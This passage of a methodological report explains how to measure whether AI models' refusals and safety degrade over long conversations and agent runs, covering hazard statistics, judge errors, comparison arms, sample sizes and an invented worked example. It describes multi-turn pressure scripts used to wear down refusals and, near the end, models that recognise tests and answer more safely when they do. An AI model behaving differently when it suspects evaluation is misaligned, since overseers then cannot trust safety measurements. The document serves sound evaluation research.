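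The effect can also hide a real decline in safety. If both risks rose by a tenth at turn 2, to 1.1% and 33%, the pooled hazard would still fall, from 15.5% to 14.3%.

Comparisons between models can also be misleading. The safeguard keeps more of the high-risk requests safe until turn 10, so more of them are left to fail then. This raises the hazard at that turn to 3.3%, against 2.2% without the safeguard, and makes the model look more dangerous. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) makes the same point about medical trials, in which an unmeasured genetic risk can make a treatment look less effective over time. It recommends reading a hazard as the rate of events among the survivors at that time, which is not necessarily any individual survivor's risk.

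More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026) proves that, if constant individual risks follow a gamma distribution, the pooled hazard is

*h*(*t*) = *h*(0) / (1 + *ct*),

where *c* is the variance of the individual hazards at the start divided by their mean. A population in which everyone has the same hazard, and that hazard falls according to this formula, would produce identical data. The falling hazard in METR's data therefore need not mean, as Hamilton suggests, that models get better as a task goes on.

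Evaluators can separate the two explanations by running each request many times and calculating the hazard at each turn separately for each request. In the example, each request's hazard would stay at either 1% or 30%. Repeated runs may not remove the mixture completely, because a chance difference in the first reply can give two runs of the same request different risks in later turns. Restarting many runs from the same prefix at turn 10 would measure the risk from that history.

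### Judges and long texts

A judge that becomes less accurate in long texts can create a trend in either direction. If *p* is the true unsafe rate, the judge reports

measured rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR,

where TPR is the share of unsafe replies it catches and FPR the share of safe replies it wrongly flags. Suppose the true rate is 10% at every position. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the judge reports 10.8%. If its TPR drops to 60% in later replies, it reports 7.8% there, and the model seems to get safer. If its FPR rises to 10% instead, it reports 18%. When most replies are safe, even a small rise in false alarms can look like a serious decline.

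Fan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that judges do worse on long runs. They asked 20 models to label steps that people had labelled. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, identified the first incorrect step, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. In the longest quarter of runs from each benchmark, judges were 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points less accurate at this, and 3.8 to 13.5 points less accurate at labelling steps in general. A hazard depends on the position of the first failure, so it is more sensitive to this loss of accuracy than an average over steps.

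The two judges that the researchers examined most closely also tended to label too many steps as correct. If that tendency grows with length, the judges will miss late failures and the agent will look more reliable than it is. But length alone may not explain the drop in accuracy. In three of the benchmarks, the longest runs failed more often, and locating an error is harder than confirming that a run has none. Adding harmless steps to a run with a known error would be a better test of the effect of length. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads agent runs in this way, but to measure whether judges prefer the longer of two runs.

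Other studies have found no general loss of accuracy with length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on six datasets and found that the relationship between length and accuracy varied by dataset. On one dataset, all four judges did best on outputs of moderate length, and on another, some did better on longer outputs. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a check of 500 facts found that a judge was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones. That judge assessed individual facts, which may be easier than finding one fault in a long transcript.

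*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of automated judges, notes that length itself can also sway a judge. Zhang and colleagues tested whether longer refusals got better safety scores. They paired each harmful request with either a terse refusal or one padded with empty text, and both kinds got the safest score. Among 998 real refusals of 6 to 95 words, longer ones scored slightly worse (the correlation between length and harmfulness was 0.21).

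This result is reassuring about short refusals, but 96% of the real ones already had the safest possible score, so padding could barely have improved it. The check also didn't cover unsafe replies. To test whether harm is harder to detect in longer replies, an evaluator could place the same unsafe sentence in replies of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 words and compare how often the judge catches it.

Some judges receive only the start of a long response. Zhang and colleagues gave one judge at most the first 3,000 characters of each response, or roughly 500 words. This made no difference in their study because they had limited responses to 100 tokens. With longer responses, the same setting would count everything after the first 3,000 characters as safe.

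Human checks help only if they include enough cases from each position. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data-analysis tasks, annotators re-marked 450 answers without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on 419. The judge had passed 22 answers that the annotators considered wrong and failed 9 that they considered right. Its overall accuracy was good, but the published totals don't separate early turns from late ones, so readers can't tell whether errors became more common in later turns. By contrast, Jamil and Schmitt report physician agreement for each of the three turns.

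With such labels, an evaluator can estimate the TPR and FPR separately at early and late positions and correct the measured rate:

*p* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects its estimates for both of the judge's error rates, and one version lets those rates differ between groups of outputs. The correction is unreliable when the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are close together, because a small error in either then changes the result a lot.

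### Incompetence that looks like safety

A model that can no longer do a task may appear to refuse it or to have become harmless, as GPT-4.1-nano did in the padded agent tasks. Scoring rules differ in how well they separate inability from caution. Zhang and colleagues used one rubric that counted any reply that did not provide the harmful content as a refusal. By that definition, the base model refused 224 of 520 harmful requests (43%), despite having no safety training. Llama Guard 3 labelled 92.5% of the same model's replies unsafe, so the two methods must have given conflicting results for at least a third of the replies.

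The scoring method from StrongREJECT has a similar weakness. It gives each reply a harm score of

(1 − *f*)(*c* + *s* − 2) / 8,

where *f* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *c* and *s* rate how convincing and specific the reply is from 1 to 5. The base model averaged 0.261, slightly better than the 0.290 of the version trained on fixed refusals, although Llama Guard found the base model's replies unsafe about twice as often. Vague or unconvincing replies probably explain much of this.

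If a model's answers become vaguer late in a long output, its harm score will improve even if the model is just as willing to help with a crime. Testing the model on harmless tasks at the same positions would reveal this, as it did in the padded agent tests. Evaluators should also report refusals, failed attempts and successful harmful answers separately, because a single harm score combines all three.

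### Users who change tactics

In a simulated conversation, the user's tenth message usually differs from the first. A model will seem to weaken over time if the user grows more persuasive, and seem to recover if the user runs out of ideas. A test with a fixed order of messages, such as Alt's robot tests, can't separate the effect of a message from the effect of its position.

New requests have the same effect even when the user isn't trying to cause harm. Fan and colleagues found that agents tended to make their first mistake later in τ²-Bench than in HotpotQA or GAIA, where many went wrong at the first step. In the late mistakes, agents often broke a policy or misunderstood what the simulated customer had just asked for. An agent can't misunderstand a request before it arrives, so the position of these mistakes depends partly on when the customer makes new requests.

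The obvious solution is to vary the order. With three kinds of pressure, an evaluator can use three scripts in which each kind appears once at each turn:

| Script | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reassurance | Authority | Cost of refusing |
| 2 | Authority | Cost of refusing | Reassurance |
| 3 | Cost of refusing | Reassurance | Authority |

If the model gives way mostly to reassurance, whichever turn it appears in, the message matters more than the turn. The evaluator should count replies to every message, including those after a first failure, because the conversations that remain safe until turn 3 are a selected group. The order can still matter, since an appeal to authority may work better after reassurance than before it. Three scripts are too few to measure every such combination, and a prepared message may not make sense after an unexpected reply.

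## How should an evaluation test and report safety by position?

Evaluators can insert the same requests at different depths, restart a model from successive points in one output, or score complete runs at every step. The design below combines all three because each can show something the others can't. It is a proposal based on published methods, not an established standard.

### Inserting the same requests at different depths

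The evaluator chooses the harmful requests and the depths before seeing any results. Each request then goes into its own copy of a long conversation, as in *Persistent Personas*. The evaluator randomly assigns each request to a conversation and, if the budget doesn't cover every depth, to a position within it, so that late positions don't receive harder requests or more persistent users. Records of real conversations don't have this protection. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) points out that longer conversations differ from shorter ones in task complexity and in how the user and the model behave.

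The request needs the same wording at every depth. Kruthof's (2026) study of research proposals, *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (also known as *Models Recall What They Violate*), used a different kind of request at the last turn. One score rose by 1.42 points out of 4 between turns 5 and 6, so it could not be compared across turns.

This test shows whether a longer conversation history makes replies to the same requests less safe. It takes fairly little work because one conversation can be reused for many requests. But the requests can be abrupt, such as a question about explosives after 40 turns of recipes, and each has to make sense without the conversation before it. The test therefore can't cover attacks that build up gradually, and it doesn't show how often real users would make such a request that late in a conversation.

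### Restarting one output

To study refusals, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut an output after successive sentences and restarted the model from each cut. The same method can help locate other failures, because the share of safe completions at each cut shows where the outcome became likely.

Ten completions at each cut means 400 completions for a 40-sentence output cut after every sentence, and the estimates are still rough. If five of the ten are safe, the 95% interval runs from 24% to 76%. If 50 of 100 were safe, it would run from 40% to 60%. An evaluator can use fewer completions by cutting after every tenth sentence, then adding cuts where the share of safe completions changes most. The evaluator should confirm any jump with new completions, because the largest of several noisy changes is usually partly due to chance.

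Of the three tests, this one has the most natural context because the model wrote the prefix itself, but some closed models don't allow it. Restarting only the outputs that ended badly can show where failures begin, but estimating how common these turning points are requires a random sample.

Restarting an agent also means restoring its files and databases. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, checked that restoring worked before their main experiments. They ran the same scripted actions in five restored copies and in the original session, and required all six to finish in the same state. All six did so in all 200 checks on one benchmark and all 20 on another.

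### Scoring complete runs

In a complete run, the evaluator lets the conversation or agent task proceed without interruption and scores every reply or step. The run should continue after the first failure, as in Salmani and Lewis's conversations, so that the evaluator can calculate the hazard, the cumulative chance of failure and the rate of all unsafe replies from the same data.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, generated 1,300 separate dialogues at each length of one, three, five and seven turns, for a total of 20,800 replies. Scoring every reply in 1,300 seven-turn dialogues would require only 9,100 replies and give a result for all seven turns. The benchmark labels each dialogue as a whole, so longer dialogues have more chances to fail. However, its judge records which turns contain unsafe replies, so results could be calculated separately for each turn.

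Complete runs show how often failures happen with a particular kind of user or task, but not why, because the user's messages, the context length and the model's earlier behaviour all change together. Rare failures also take many runs to study. If one run in 1,000 fails, 3,000 runs will produce only about three failures.

### Comparison arms

A lower safe rate after 40 turns could come from the amount of text, its content, the model's own mistakes or the distance from an instruction. To separate these causes, the evaluator puts the same requests after different histories. Each row of the table compares two of them:

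| First arm | Second arm | Cause that the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Empty history | Ordinary history | Everything before the request, taken together |
| Empty history | Neutral padding of equal length | Context length |
| Neutral padding of equal length | History with the model's errors corrected | The content of an ordinary conversation, apart from the model's errors |
| History with the model's errors corrected | Ordinary history | The model's own errors |
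| Ordinary history with a neutral note | Ordinary history with the instruction repeated | Repeating the instruction |

The padding should have as many tokens as the ordinary history, counted with the tested model's tokenizer. Gamage's neutral tool descriptions averaged 620 tokens each, compared with 482 for the cloud tools they replaced, so a set of 20 was about 2,800 tokens longer. A mismatch like this can make context length look more important than it is.

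The padding should also keep the same number of turns. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original length. In 264 conversations about tasks such as coding and maths, the short version raised the final score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the long version raised it by 0.068. The improvement therefore came from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening the context.

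The evaluator corrects a history by replacing the model's unsafe replies with safe ones and leaving everything else unchanged. Sinha and colleagues corrected arithmetic errors in the same way. Gamage leaves to future work a similar test of instruction-following that uses an error-free history.

Correcting an agent's history without correcting the data it saved can make later work less accurate. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents that had just saved a wrong value, then had another model continue. When the history was edited to show that the agent had saved the right value, the second model got 44% of the remaining items right, compared with 50% when the history was left unedited. With a truthful note about the mistake, it got 66% right, compared with 51% with a neutral note of the same length. An evaluator who corrects an agent's history should therefore correct its files and databases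 too.

The neutral note matters because any text inserted just before a request might change the reply. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit at turns 2 and 3, then obeyed it at turn 4 after a reminder. A single conversation can't show whether the model would have recovered without the reminder. In Kruthof's larger test, having models revisit their constraints reduced violations in some but not others.

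### How many cases are needed

To detect a fall in the safe rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, an evaluation needs about

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent cases at each depth. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, *z*₁ is 1.96. With 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, *z*₂ is 0.84. A fall from 95% to 90% then needs 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 cases per depth. A fall from 95% to 93% needs about 2,200. With 30 cases per depth, the number in most of Gamage's tests, the safe rate would have to fall from 95% to about 70%.

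Testing the same requests at both depths reduces the number of requests needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, and the same method works for two depths. Suppose 7% of requests get a safe reply early and an unsafe one late, while 2% do the reverse. The safe rate still falls by five points, but about 275 requests are enough to detect the drop.

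When a model has no failures in a test, the evaluator can still calculate an upper limit for its failure rate. With no failures in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. No failures in 300 cases gives an upper limit of about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no failures. The limit applies only to the depth tested, so a test at turn 1 doesn't provide a limit for turn 40.

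Repeating each request several times helps less than adding new requests. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions vary widely in difficulty, four answers per question halve the variance of the average score, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. If a single token determines whether the model refuses or complies, every reply at temperature zero would be a refusal even if the chance of complying rose from 10% to 40% between turns 1 and 40. Safety tests should use the same temperature as the product.

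### Why turns from one conversation are not independent

Replies from the same conversation share a topic, a user and much of their context, and each reply becomes part of the context for the next. Ten replies from one conversation therefore provide less information than one reply from each of ten conversations. If each conversation supplies *m* replies with an average correlation of ρ, then *N* replies are worth roughly

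*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For example, 600 replies from 60 conversations with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 214. The same problem arises when many conversations start from one harmful request. They can give a precise rate for that request but reveal little about others.

Treating related measurements as independent can make results look much more certain than they are. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage tripled after allowing for related questions. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) covers 202 conversations between people and chatbots. Of 81 associations that looked statistically significant when every turn counted as independent, 34 (42%) were no longer significant after a correction. The conversations came from only five users and the study was about detecting manipulation, so the percentage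 may differ for refusals.

A simple way to account for the links between turns in a conversation is to resample whole conversations. The evaluator draws conversations at random with replacement, keeps all the turns in each, and recalculates the curve. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results at each depth forms the 95% interval for that depth. Reports should state the number of conversations and distinct requests as well as the number of replies.

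### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chat assistant refuses harmful requests less reliably in long conversations. All figures here are invented. Before testing, the company chooses turn depths of 0, 10, 20 and 40, with 0 versus 40 as the main comparison. It generates 600 conversations of 40 turns with simulated users, who occasionally ask for something harmful, and scores every reply.

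The company then randomly pairs each conversation with a new harmful request and a new harmless one. It inserts each request at each of the four depths, using a separate copy of the conversation every time. It includes conversations that have already had a failure, because leaving them out would make the later depths look safer than they are.

| Turn depth | Safe replies to inserted harmful requests (95% interval) | Refusals of inserted harmless requests | Complete runs still at risk of a first failure | Cumulative failure in complete runs |
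|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% (93.0–96.5%) | 4.0% | 600 | 0% |
| 10 | 93.0% (90.7–94.8%) | 4.2% | 588 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 90.0% (87.3–92.2%) | 3.8% | 570 | 5.0% |
| 40 | 89.0% (86.2–91.3%) | 4.0% | 528 | 12.0% |

The share of harmful requests that got a safe reply fell by six points (95% interval 3.5 to 8.5) between the start of the conversation and the point after 40 turns. Of the 600 harmful requests, 48 got a safe reply at the start and an unsafe one after 40 turns, while 12 got an unsafe reply first and a safe one later. The assistant still refused about 4% of harmless requests, so it had not become less likely to refuse requests in general.

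In the complete runs, the chance of a first failure was 2.0% in the first ten turns, 3.1% in the next ten, and an average of about 3.8% per ten turns after that. If it had stayed at 2.0% per ten turns, cumulative failure by turn 40 would have been 7.8% instead of 12.0%.

The comparison arms suggest why safety fell. 94.5% of replies were safe after neutral padding as long as the 40-turn history, and 93.0% were safe after the real history with its unsafe replies corrected. Context length therefore accounts for 0.5 points of the fall, the content of an ordinary conversation for 1.5, and the assistant's own errors for 4.0. The two smaller effects could easily be due to chance.

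Seventy-two of the 600 conversations contained an unsafe reply, so the company had to rerun only those for the corrected arm. Correction raised the number of safe replies in these conversations from 42 to 66. Repeating the safety instruction just before the request gave a safe rate of 92.5%, compared with 89.5% for a neutral note of the same length.

The company can conclude that refusals became less reliable over 40 turns, mainly in conversations where the assistant had already given an unsafe reply. Resetting a conversation after such a reply looks more promising than limiting the length of every conversation. The company could also regenerate the 72 first unsafe replies, starting from successive sentences in each, to see whether they went wrong in their opening words. The results apply only to this system prompt and these simulated users, and they don't show how reliable refusals would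 be at turn 80.

### What to report

A report on safety by position should contain:

- the safe rate at each tested position, with its interval, the scale (token, sentence, turn or step) and the number of independent cases
- the worst position
- the difference from the start, with its own interval
- cumulative failure in complete runs, with the number still at risk
- an average weighted by real usage lengths
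- refusals of harmless requests at the same positions.

The worst depth needs a second test, because the lowest of several measurements is usually a little too low by chance. If the true safe rate were 95% at each of five depths, and each depth were tested with 600 cases, the lowest measured rate would average about 94%. Testing the worst depth again with new requests removes this bias.

The difference from the start can be more reliable than the rates themselves. In Kruthof's study, two models judged the same runs for obedience on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.4 gave scores about half a point lower than Claude Opus 4.6, but both found nearly the same fall from single replies to conversations with pressure (0.34 and 0.32 points). Judges that agree can still be wrong about the size of the fall. On a smaller set of runs, human raters found a fall of 1.11 points, while the automatic judge found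 0.42.

The usage-weighted average estimates how safe the model is for the people who actually use it:

average = Σ *w*(*k*) × rate(*k*), summed over depths *k*,

where *w*(*k*) is the share of users' messages sent at depth *k*. The weights should count messages, not conversations, because a long conversation contains more of them. Suppose 85% of messages in the company's product come at depths below 5, 12% at 5 to 14, 2.5% at 15 to 29 and 0.5% later. Using the rate at the nearest tested depth, the average is 94.6%. In a product with much longer sessions, where those shares are 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%, the same assistant would average 91.3%.

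This average is unsuitable for judging deliberate misuse. An attacker can choose the depth, so the worst position is the better guide.

### Cost and multiple comparisons

The company's complete runs require 24,000 replies. The inserted requests add 4,800 and the comparison arms another 1,872. Generating a fresh conversation for every inserted request would have taken 84,000 replies for the histories alone, so most of the saving comes from reusing each conversation. Later replies are still more expensive because the model has to read the whole history. A team with less money could test only the start and one late depth, which would show whether safety had changed but not when.

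Testing many depths, models and behaviours also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of this problem. For the other comparisons, Holm's method compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Gamage planned for 720 comparisons of this kind. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison between models, including any a researcher might leave out of a report.

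### Artificial histories and models that recognise tests

A recorded conversation history may contain replies that the tested model would never have written. *TurnWise* (2026) found that earlier replies from a weaker model changed the tested models' scores but usually not their ranking. That result concerns general quality, not safety, but it suggests using shared histories to compare models, and histories containing a model's own replies to estimate its failure rate.

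When Li and colleagues edited one of a model's earlier replies, they kept the user's later messages the same, although a real user might have responded differently. Their results therefore leave out any effect the edit would have had through the user's responses. Complete runs with a responsive simulated user include that effect, but the user's messages then differ between runs.

Models can also notice that someone has inserted or edited text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that an unfamiliar writing style mainly made models more likely to identify inserted text as foreign, while text that went against a model's preferences mainly made the model return to its usual answer. In one test, the evaluation software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue. Evaluators should therefore inspect the exact text sent to the model and write corrections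 in the model's own style. They shouldn't assume that a model missed an edit just because it didn't mention it, since most models almost never mentioned replaced replies when only asked to continue.

A model's ability to recognise tests could also create a false trend. Suppose a model always refuses when it recognises a test and gives safe replies 90% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 40% of tests at the start of a conversation but only 10% after 40 turns, its measured safe rate falls from 94% to 91%, although its behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed. To check for this, evaluators can copy the conversation at each depth and ask the model in the copy whether it is a test, then do the same with real conversations of the same length. The wording of the question should stay fixed, because Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that detection rates depended heavily on how they asked.
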